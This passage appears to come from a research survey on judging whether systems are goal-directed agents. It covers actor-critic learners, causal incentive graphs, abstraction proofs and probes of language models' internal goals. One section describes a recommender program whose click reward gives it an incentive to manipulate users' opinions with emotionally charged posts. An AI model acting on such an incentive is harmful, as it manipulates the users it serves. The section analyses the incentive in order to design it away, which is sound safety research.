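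They also consider a stone that craves cheese and can't move, and accept that the theorem may handle this case. This answer depends on the list of actions. If the observer lists "left", "stay" and "right" and assumes that each would have its usual effect, a stone that always stays put scores 0.41 for avoiding cheese on its right. The stone scores 0 only if the observer knows that it couldn't have moved.

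It is harder to tell whether the mouse wants cheese in general or this particular piece. In a grid with only one piece, both goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Adding a second piece can make their predictions and scores differ. Suppose there is cheddar on the left, brie on the right and nothing straight ahead, and the mouse must choose one of the three directions. The table shows the scores for two mice.

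| Mouse | Score for wanting cheddar | Score for wanting any cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Takes each cheese half the time | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The narrower goal fits the first mouse better, and the broader goal fits the second. But the first mouse might like all cheese equally and always turn left out of habit. The narrow goal would then fit better for the wrong reason, as it did near the cliff. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and whether it would go for cheese in a different grid. Similarly, an experimenter can swap the cheddar and the brie to see whether the mouse still turns left.

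MEG can't do this on its own, because it scores behaviour only in situations that arise under the policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. They suggest that scoring a system under interventions might separate its true goals from those that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

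No experiment on a mouse could settle some versions of the puzzle. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legal rights to cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it. Nothing a mouse does could depend on the answer, so the two possible goals will always get the same score. That is a reason to doubt that there is any fact about which one the mouse has, but not that it is after the cheese.

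## An actor-critic learner: the level of description

When a system consists of parts that adapt to one another, an observer has to decide whether to count one agent or several. In an actor-critic learner, for example, which is a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither component aims at the reward itself, but the learner as a whole ends up pursuing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls behaviour emergent when a whole exhibits it but none of its parts does individually, and it counts dangerous emergent goals among the risks of groups of AI agents.

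### Two components, two goals

Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner that takes only one action per run. Suppose it can press one of two levers. The left lever opens a hatch 20% of the time and the right lever 70% of the time. The learner has a 90% chance of getting a reward of 1 when the hatch is open and a 10% chance when it is shut. The critic keeps a table with one reward prediction per lever, and after training it predicts 0.26 for the left lever and 0.66 for the right. The actor's score is the prediction for the lever it presses, so it presses the right-hand lever. The critic's score is minus the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward.

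Suppose an experimenter swaps the levers' effects on the hatch. The critic learns the new values and the actor switches to the left lever. But the actor responds to the hatch only through the critic, so if the experimenter holds the critic's table fixed, the right lever's score doesn't change and the actor keeps pressing it.

The interventional test therefore finds two agents. Pressing a lever is a decision that serves the predicted reward, and filling in the table is one that serves accuracy. The critic responds to changes in the levers, but it would stop responding if the hatch no longer affected the reward, so the hatch is not one of its goals.

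### Reading incentives off a graph

Safety researchers often want to know which variables a system has reason to influence as a means to its goal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines this as an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent makes its best decision, but a variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the best decision's other effects stay the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this change would alter its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows.

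They prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Whether the incentive actually exists, and how strong it is, also depends on the numbers in the model.

One example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program may have a control incentive on the user's opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The graph then has no path from the posts to the reward through the user's later opinions.

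Kenton and colleagues show that this graph can mislead. If the designers train the user model on past clicks, its predictions will reflect how earlier posts changed people's opinions. If people became easier to sway, the predictions would change, and so would the program's policy. The program would then be adapting to how it influences people, although the graph has no chain through their opinions. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentives can be read off a graph only if the rules behind its non-decision variables don't respond to other rules.

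### Three graphs of one learner

The actor-critic analysis answers an objection that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised privately in 2019. He pointed out that an apparently reasonable graph of this learner leads to the wrong conclusion about its incentives. In that graph, the critic is the only agent and the actor is an ordinary part of the environment.

In the lever example, arrows run from the lever to the hatch, from the hatch to the reward, and from the reward to the critic's accuracy. Arrows also run from the lever and the critic's table to the predicted reward, and from the predicted reward to accuracy. No arrow runs from the table to the lever, because the actor doesn't use the table during a run. Training has already fitted the actor's policy to the table.

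| Graph | Decisions and goals | Chains from decision to goal | Control incentive on the hatch or the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | The lever serves predicted reward; the table serves accuracy | Lever → predicted reward; table → predicted reward → accuracy | None for either agent separately, but the criterion covers only single-decision graphs |
| Critic as the only agent | The table serves accuracy | Table → predicted reward → accuracy | None |
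| Whole learner as one agent | The lever serves reward | Lever → hatch → reward | On both |

The learner presses whichever lever opens the hatch more often, and would switch if the levers were swapped. The graph with the critic as the only agent therefore wrongly implies that nothing in the system is trying to open the hatch. The interventional test shows this mistake, because the actor changes its policy when the experimenter changes how its score is calculated, so it cannot be an ordinary part of the environment.

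But correcting the mistake doesn't produce the right answer about incentives. The two-agent graph has two decisions, so the criterion doesn't apply to it. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and they leave that version for others to develop.

The coarse graph does give the expected answer. The learner presses the right lever, and its expected reward is 0.66. If the hatch alone had behaved as it does after a press of the left lever, the expected reward would have been 0.26. The learner therefore has a control incentive on the hatch.

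The interventional test also supports this graph if the observer models only the lever, the hatch and the reward. Leaving out the critic makes its learning part of the rule for pressing levers, just as leaving out the blueprint made the designer part of the thermometer's rule. Kenton and colleagues call the coarse graph an accurate but less detailed description of the same system, though they don't explain in general when an observer may leave parts out.

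### When a coarse description is valid

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give such an account in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They first define an agent relative to a utility function and a rationality rule. The idea of a rationality rule comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which presents a framework for causal models with several decision-makers. The rule specifies which policies count as rational in each situation, where a situation includes everybody else's policy. Under the usual rule, best response, a policy is rational if no other policy gives higher expected utility while everything else stays fixed. A variable is an agent if its policy is rational in every situation.

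This definition is very permissive, since any policy is a best response for something that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations, which excludes the rock in the pipe. This condition is still weak, because anything that adapts, for any reason or none, still counts as a non-trivial agent with no preferences. Kenton and colleagues use a stricter test, checking that a decision adapts for the sake of its effects.

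To compare a detailed model with a coarse one, the observer specifies three things:

- Which detailed variables each coarse variable stands for. No detailed variable can belong to two coarse ones, but the observer may drop some altogether.
- How to translate the values of the detailed variables into coarse values.
- How to translate changes to the detailed rules into changes to the coarse rules. This translation can leave some changes out.

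The coarse model is a mechanized abstraction of the detailed one if the two agree when nothing changes and under every change that the observer can translate. They agree under a change if making it in the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the change and running the coarse model. A strong mechanized abstraction also requires every setting of each coarse rule to be the translation of some detailed setting.

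Proposition 17 of the paper states that the single-agent model of the actor-critic learner is a strong mechanized abstraction of the two-agent model, and that its agent plays a best response with reward as its utility. The proof is a direct calculation. In the two-agent model, the critic computes the expected reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the higher value. In the single-agent model, the agent compares the same two values. The models therefore choose the same action for every setting of the hatch and the reward, and they break ties the same way.

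The definition excludes many other coarse models of the lever example. In one, the learner always presses the right lever, which is correct until somebody swaps the levers. In another, the learner wants the hatch open. This model still predicts correctly after the swap, but it fails if the experimenter starts rewarding a shut hatch more than an open one. The learner then starts pressing the left lever, which keeps the hatch shut more often, and only the model in which the learner aims at reward predicts this change.

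The two-agent model is also valid, since any model is an abstraction of itself. So one valid description has two agents and another has one, and they attribute lever-pressing to different goals. They don't contradict each other about anything that both can express. The difference matters if an engineer freezes the critic's table and then swaps the levers. The actor will keep pressing the right lever and its average reward will fall to 0.26, whereas a reward-seeking agent would switch levers. This doesn't count against the coarse model, because the observer left the critic out of it and so can't translate a change to the critic into the model's terms. Predicting what happens when the critic fails requires the detailed model.

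The proposition also depends on the critic being right about both levers, and Jørgensen and colleagues build it that way. The critic's score depends only on its prediction for the lever the actor presses. Suppose it correctly predicts 0.26 for the left lever but predicts 0 for the right. The actor presses the left lever, where the critic's prediction is accurate on average. Neither can improve its score by changing on its own, so both play best responses, but they miss the better lever indefinitely. For a real learner, the coarse description is therefore valid only if training has made the critic accurate about actions that the actor doesn't usually take.

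### Ruling out agents at a higher level

According to Proposition 16, a coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if the coarse model is a strong mechanized abstraction, the rules behind the detailed variables that make up the coarse variable don't respond to anything, and the translation preserves all distinctions among the coarse variable's direct causes.

The reasoning is that any two situations in the coarse model correspond to two sets of changes in the detailed model. The detailed rules are the same in both, so the coarse rule should be the same too. So merging a thousand frozen programs into one variable would not produce something that adapts.

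An example shows why the translation must preserve distinctions. Suppose a fixed device presses a button when a lamp is green and does nothing when it is blue, but an observer records only that the lamp is on. If somebody changes the lamp from mostly green to mostly blue, the device seems to change its policy from usually pressing when the lamp is on to usually not pressing, even though it still responds to each color as it did before.

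The proposition also seems to need an unstated condition, as the thermometer example shows. In the full model, the workshop's rule for turning blueprints into thermometers doesn't respond to anything. An observer who drops the blueprint is left with the thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The thermometer has no direct causes in this smaller model, so no distinctions are lost. If we translate only two changes to the workshop's rule, "always build Celsius" and "always build Fahrenheit", the smaller model meets the definition of a strong mechanized abstraction. But when the buyers switch to Fahrenheit, the designer changes the blueprint and Fahrenheit thermometers appear. The thermometer is therefore a non-trivial agent in the smaller model, which the proposition rules out.

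The proof assumes that fixed rules for the detailed variables leave their behaviour unchanged, but this assumption fails here because the thermometer depends on a dropped variable whose own rule adapts. Requiring the coarse model to keep everything that directly influences the variables being studied would exclude this case. With this requirement, the result would still be useful, but before applying it an observer would have to check that the model had not left out any adaptive part of the system, such as a designer or a training process.

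### The same players under another rationality rule

The number of agents can also depend on the rationality rule. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who share a utility and each pick 0 or 1. They get 1 point if both pick 0, 2 points if both pick 1 and nothing if their choices differ.

A single agent who controlled both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two players who each play a best response may also both settle on 0, because picking 1 earns nothing if the other player picks 0. The detailed model has two stable outcomes and the single-agent model has one, so the two players don't form a collective agent.

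Jørgensen and colleagues then replace best response with "first mover" rationality, under which each player chooses as if the other will see the choice and respond to it. Both players now pick 1, and the single-agent model becomes a valid abstraction. If two outcomes were equally good, the players would also need compatible ways of breaking ties. The interventional test, by contrast, merges players who share a utility under either kind of rationality.

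First-mover reasoning can also stop a collective agent from acting as one. Suppose the critic in the lever example chooses its table knowing that the actor will follow it. Its accuracy depends on how predictable the reward is. The best possible prediction has an average squared error of 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224 after a right press and 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192 after a left press. The critic therefore does better if it predicts 0 for the right lever, which sends the actor to the left one. Both components have the same goals as before, but the learner no longer maximises reward, so the single-agent model fails.

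An observer can often find out which rule applies. Someone who knows the training algorithm can check whether it adjusts the critic for its effect on the actor, and an experimenter can see which lever the learner ends up pressing. So although the verdict depends on the rationality rule, facts about the system partly determine which rule to use here.

### Five countries as five agents

Most groups will match a single agent only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues test how well voters can be modelled this way, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total, a citizen's utility is

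a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens thus benefit from some pollution at home and suffer from the total. The experimenters reduce citizens' taste for pollution by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate the new equilibrium, in which no citizen would gain by voting differently.

The coarse model contains five agents, one per country, with utilities of the same form. In equilibrium, country c pollutes

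q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c·Q,

where α_c measures the country's appetite for pollution and δ_c its concern about the world total. The experimenters estimate δ_c from how the country reacts to changes abroad. They then train a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate what happened to the 1,000 citizens into a value of α_c for each country. Finally, they test the predictions on 500 new sets of changes.

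They compare three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictatorship, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. The baseline always predicts the equilibrium from before the changes, averaged over the draws under random dictatorship. The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

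| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are agents | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictatorship | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result mainly measures how well the network learned. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the coarse model assumes, so the researchers knew beforehand that a perfect translation existed. The median voting result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that the country model would fit.

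The result for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it looks, though. For any pollution levels, setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c·Q) makes them an equilibrium among five agents. The network can base each country's α_c on every citizen in the world, so it could in principle fit a country that set its pollution by any fixed formula, including one that polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less. A low error shows that the outcome is predictable from the changes to citizens' preferences. To test whether countries act as agents, the experimenters could let each country's α_c depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country responds to changes abroad using only that country's concern about total pollution.

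The failure of random dictatorship can also be attributed to the coarse model, which makes a single prediction for each country and leaves out which dictator was drawn. After the draw, each country behaves exactly like an agent with the dictator's utility, because the simulation calculates the equilibrium from the dictators' preferences. An observer who includes the dictator's identity would find five agents whose goals change with every draw, much like the triangle that switches balloons.

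### How freely may the observer translate?

The voting experiment gave the network a lot of freedom in translating changes to citizens into changes to countries. Jørgensen and colleagues allow this freedom in general. They require the translation to be consistent with how coarse variables are matched to detailed ones, and hold that any further restrictions should come from the context.

Without further restrictions, a perverse description can pass. In the lever example, reward follows 26% of presses of the left lever and 66% of presses of the right. Suppose the observer models only the lever and the reward, and claims that the learner wants to avoid reward. The translation can make this claim fit by leaving the chance of reward unchanged for the lever the learner will press, and raising the other lever's chance to halfway between that lever's 66% and 100%. The coarse model then gives the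 left lever an 83% chance of reward and the right lever 66%, so an agent that dislikes reward presses the right one, as the learner does. If the experimenter swaps the levers, the translation swaps the figures and the coarse model is correct again.

This is a valid mechanized abstraction as long as no lever is certain to give a reward and the observer never translates changes to the actor's own policy. It isn't a strong one, because a strong abstraction must also cover an experimenter who forces the learner to press the left lever, and the coarse model would then predict a reward 83% of the time instead of 26%. Requiring strong abstractions therefore rules this one out, and Proposition 17 meets that requirement.

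In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough translation can make any neural network match any algorithm. Researchers test for a match by replacing part of the network's internal state with the state from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In one experiment, language models with random, untrained weights passed 100% of these checks for an algorithm that works out which person in a sentence receives something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the same problem and considers whether limiting translations to "natural" parts of a system might help exclude contrived cases.

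Allowing only simple translations helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but affects nothing. A simple linear translation can combine this neuron with the part of the model that controls the verb. The checks then suggest that gender determines the verb, because the translation itself connects the two. *Parasite Features* reports similar false matches in trained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

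These results suggest that a claim to have found a collective agent is no stronger than the reasons for its translation. They concern algorithms, and don't show that every system is an abstraction of every agent. The reasons for the translation are strong for the actor-critic learner, because each variable in the coarse model stands for itself. The voting network had to learn its translation from 1,000 examples, so a successful prediction is weaker evidence about whether the countries are agents.

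### Splitting one agent into many

An observer can also divide an agent into smaller ones. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, which are higher for outcomes it favours. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the results for each outcome, and rescale the products to add up to one.

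Under this rule, a mouse that goes left or right with equal probability could be an equal mixture of two subagents, one that gives left a probability of 80% and one that gives right a probability of 80%. Both figures could also be 90%. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. The mouse behaves the same under every split, so watching it can't show which subagents it contains, if any.

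They narrow the possibilities by asking whether each subagent benefits from the combination. A subagent's welfare is the average logarithm of its own probabilities, and the subagent benefits if this average is higher when the group's probabilities determine the outcome than when its own do. With only two outcomes, no combination of two different subagents can help one without harming the other, so the mouse's supposed subagents never both benefit.

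With three outcomes, both subagents can benefit. Suppose both give cheddar a probability of 60%. One gives brie 39.99% and stilton 0.01%, and the other swaps the last two figures. An equal mixture gives cheddar about 98%, because each subagent effectively vetoes the other's second choice. Each subagent's welfare rises from −0.67 to −0.60.

Lee and colleagues also consider averaging the subagents' probabilities, which amounts to picking one subagent at random and letting it decide. Under that rule, no combination can benefit one subagent without harming another. Mutual benefit also doesn't carry over from one level to the next. An agent may gain by joining a group even though one of its own subagents loses, so a stable group of agents needn't be a stable group of their subagents.

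The theory does not require subagents to correspond to anything identifiable inside the system, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The actor and the critic, by contrast, are identifiable parts, so an engineer can freeze the critic alone and watch the actor keep pressing the wrong lever. To freeze the mouse's left-favouring subagent, someone would first have to find a part of the mouse that corresponds to it.

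## A language model in a grid: looking inside the system

An observer who can look inside a system may hope to avoid some of these choices. Anyone with a neural network's weights can record its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input. If the activations showed the network's goal and how it represented its surroundings, the observer would not have to pick the goal from a list.

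In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model was given a grid as text and had to move a marker to a goal square, one step at a time, in as few steps as possible. The 300 grids were 7 to 15 cells on a side and ranged from open floor to mazes with no loops. The researchers ran the model ten times on each grid and checked whether each move lay on a shortest route.

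On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal in this sense, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no statistically significant difference, but useless objects could distract the model. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The moves alone don't show whether the model had getting the key as a goal or had lost track of its original goal.

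### Decoding a map

Just before the model begins to reason about a move, it processes a few formatting tokens, which themselves carry no information about the grid. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations at these tokens in a middle layer. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contains the marker, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lies outside the grid. Applying the probe to every cell produces a map.

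Whether the model appears to contain a map of the grid depends on the probe. According to Arghal and colleagues, a probe with a hidden layer classified 69% to 75% of cells correctly, depending on the size of the grid. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, classified 20% to 39% correctly. They conclude that the model encodes a coarse map in a non-linear way. This is plausible, but a more powerful probe might also build a map itself from information that the model never combines. The same worry applies to the flexible translations that Sutter and colleagues used to match networks to algorithms, and they found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

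The decoded map is also imprecise. On the largest grids, the probe labels about 12 cells as the goal. To get a single map, the researchers kept only the most likely cell for the marker and for the goal. On the largest grids, these cells were correct at most 40% of the time, though on average they were less than two steps from the correct ones. The decoded map's accuracy also falls from 75% to 60% once the model has finished reasoning.

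### Two standards for the same moves

Suppose the goal is to the right of the marker, but the decoded map puts it to the left. A step left is then suboptimal on the true grid but optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

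On the largest grids, 21.3% of moves were suboptimal on the true grid, and 60.1% of those were optimal on the decoded map, which is about 12.8% of all moves. In the other direction, 21.5% of moves were suboptimal on the decoded map. The paper's appendix reports that 61.1% of those were optimal on the true grid, which is about 13.1% of all moves.

| The move is optimal on | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
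|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| The true grid only | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| The decoded map only | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Neither | 1.4% | 8.5% |

(The paper also prints an "agreement" figure, described as the share of moves that are optimal on both maps. On the smallest grids it is higher than the share that are optimal on the decoded map, so it must measure something else.)

On the largest grids, changing the standard reverses the judgement on about a quarter of the moves but leaves the overall score almost the same, at 78.5% instead of 78.7%. On the smallest grids, it lowers the score from 97.3% to 90.1%. An observer who used the decoded map would rate the model as less goal-directed on these smallest grids, which the model handles best.

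If the model were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid. At every grid size they fit the decoded map worse, though sometimes only slightly. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because a single map leaves out the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for the 3, 5 or 10 likeliest positions of the marker and goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But some of this improvement is automatic, because extra positions can only add to the moves that count as optimal. If the candidate goals were on all sides of the marker, for example, a step in any direction would count. A fair comparison would use the same number of positions scattered at random around the true ones.

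The 57.9% figure also needs to be compared with chance. On open floor, when the goal is diagonally across from the marker, two of the four directions are optimal, so a random move would be right half the time. Another probe in the study used the model's activations from before it reasoned to predict its next move, and was right 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The map probe may have used the same information, since a model that is about to go left probably has its goal on the left. If so, the decoded map would partly reflect the moves it is supposed to explain.

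The researchers also tested whether the recorded activations influence the model's moves by replacing them, on small grids, with activations from a similar grid where the marker or the goal was somewhere else. The model never changed its move in 456 trials that replaced one layer at a time, including trials at the tokens the probe reads. Replacing all the layers at once did change the move, but that is nearly equivalent to giving the model the other grid. The probe therefore detects information present in the network, but nobody has shown that the model uses it to choose moves.

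### Allowing for what a model can do

Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use grids in which fog hid the distant cells. They dropped the plan because both the model and GPT-5.1, a much stronger one, backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models were unable to do better or weren't acting on the goal.

Everitt and colleagues designed their 2025 score to separate these explanations. It runs from 0 for random performance to 1 for the best performance a model's abilities allow. They estimate those abilities by testing the model on each part of a task separately. All the tasks involve three to five blocks, and each measurement of a block's height has a typical error of 10%.

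| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating one block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite distractions and random slips | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
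| Combined | Do all this after measuring the blocks | All of the above |

For example, suppose there are three blocks of 6, 8 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best pair makes 18. When the model only has to measure, its estimates are good enough to identify the best pair 90% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise, which would give an average of 17.8 cm. In the full task, it measures hastily and averages 17.2 cm. Its score is (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or 0.67.

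If the model measures just as hastily when measuring is its only job, its abilities would appear to allow only 17.2 cm, and it would score 1. The score can therefore detect slack only if the model puts more effort into the parts than into the whole task. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption, and add that a model that scores 1 on one breakdown of a task may score lower on another. The observer must therefore also choose how to divide the task.

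They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most scored below 1, the full score, especially when they had to gather information. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a full score for either. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

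Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers tested whether length explained the drop. They took the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little but did not close the gap.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a measure of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is good evidence that the score captures a lasting difference between the models. However, the researchers always scored the models against the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of these other goals very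 effectively.

All eight models are now out of date. In Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning problems, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-5 did about as well as conventional programs. A model that plans better won't necessarily get a higher goal-directedness score, because the standard it is scored against also rises.

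*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) applied a very different measure to newer models. The models wrote plans while playing the board game Risk, and the study counted how many plans mentioned the final objective. Gemini mentioned it in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Turns whose plans mentioned the objective gained more territory on average, but nearly all of those plans were Gemini's, so this may only mean that Gemini's turns gained more. A player can also try to win without mentioning the objective in every plan.

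### Classifying networks by their internals

In a 2024 workshop paper, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness itself, without looking for maps or tasks. They reasoned that systems trained on rare rewards have to look further ahead and so should be more goal-directed. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of the solutions and others from a single random token in each. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations. On models trained with a different set of problems, the classifier rated those that had learned from one token highest, those that had learned from ten lower, and those that had learned from every token lowest.

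The classifier had found a real difference, but it is doubtful that this was a difference in goal-directedness. The researchers had chosen to label training on one random token as more goal-directed. On average, the error on a random token equals the mean error over all tokens, so both kinds of training push the model in the same direction, and learning from one token is just noisier.

Their classifiers for a simulated taxi game, which rated policies rather than activations, also failed a test. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was. They also acknowledge that classifiers are hard to check because nobody has a set of systems already known to be goal-directed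 or not.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried a simpler problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Neither kind of probe did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

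A toy example suggests another explanation. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, and answers "yes" if the result is positive. With weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), it answers "yes" to positive inputs, and with (1, −1) or (−1, 1), it answers "yes" to negative ones. No linear probe on the weights can sort all four networks correctly by task, but you can identify a network's task by multiplying its two weights or by running it on a single input.

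Larger networks make the problem worse. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) explains that changing the order of the neurons in a hidden layer changes the weights but not what the network does. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and a probe that reads raw weights has to learn that they are all equivalent. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes a probe that ignores the order by design. If the networks had no hidden layer, neuron order can't explain why the linear probe failed. Their weights would directly describe the line between the two clouds, so the probe should have succeeded unless both tasks called for nearly the same line. In that case, the networks had learned nearly the same thing.

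Other researchers have recovered this kind of information. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) found measurable traces of the training data in the weights of 16,000 networks. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) lists identifying a network's training dataset among the established uses of methods that analyze weights. The experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard therefore shows that two kinds of probe failed on one pair of tasks, which is weak evidence against the possibility of reading goals from networks in general. The networks in this experiment also sort points and take no actions, so their tasks are goals only in a loose sense.

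Their conceptual argument holds even though the experiment is weak. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Even a perfect reading of its brain would reveal only "yellow", and an observer would have to look at the mouse's surroundings to conclude that it is after cheese. The map probe in the grid study has the same limitation, since it could output only the five categories that the researchers had given it.

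### Transplanting a goal

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide the best internal evidence so far in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, lists of small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and the researchers found 122 whose output specified the next job. When they copied the output of these heads from a Python program into a C++ program, the model did the copied job in C++ up to 96% of the time.

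This is stronger evidence than the decoded map, because changing the activations changes what the model does. It also goes beyond a record of behaviour, because the activations identify the job before the model has written any code for it, and the same activations produce different code in different languages.

The method also spares the observer some of the work of listing goals. The researchers can feed the heads' output into a second run of the model and ask for a description in words. Three tokens before the code for a job began, these descriptions matched the job over 90% of the time. In 39 other kinds of task, where the model had to infer a rule from examples, they matched the rule only 36% of the time. Readings made without a list of goals are therefore much less reliable outside the setting where the researchers found the heads.

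Sen Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the model has goals. Its design prevents it from carrying a single internal state through a long piece of code. Instead, it seems to keep rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read in the instructions, the model switched to the substituted job about 94% of the time. The model has no goals on philosophical accounts that require a goal to be a single state lasting until the job is done, but other accounts require only that the goal be retrieved whenever it is needed, as people may do.

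Whether the system stores its goal also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, because the lasting record of the goal is in the prompt. The system stores its goal if the prompt is part of it, but only responds to instructions if the prompt is an input. An observer has to make the same choice to decide whether a model that learns within its context has changed its policy. Recording more activations won't settle the choice, because both descriptions fit every recording.

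Even a perfect reading of the model's internal state would not determine the standard of success. Suppose a probe showed that the model in the grid represented the goal as being on the left when it was on the right. A step to the left would make sense given that mistake, but would take the marker further from the goal. An engineer deciding whether to improve the model's perception of the grid or its planning should judge the step by the model's internal map, while someone who only needs the marker to reach the goal should judge it by the actual grid.

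## Is agency still an objective property?

The agency verdict depended on the frame in all six cases, but some observers had much more freedom to choose a frame than others. The triangle has two rows in the table because changing the prior and changing the list of hypotheses had different effects.

| Case | What the observer changed | Effect on the verdict | What limits the choice | Converting one verdict into another |
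|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle going straight to a balloon | Prior odds | "Agent" became "device" below 1 to 944 | How common agents are; longer runs | Both ways: multiply the prior odds by 944 |
| Triangle changing balloons | List of hypotheses | "Device" became "agent" | How well each list predicts | Only by going back to the moves |
| Universal simplicity prior | Programming language | The maximum confidence in "agent" changed | Very little, since nobody has found a neutral language | The odds differ by at most a fixed factor, which may be huge |
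| Thermometer | Variables | The decision moved from the blueprint to the thermometer, or disappeared | Variables must be measurable and settable | From the full model to the smaller ones |
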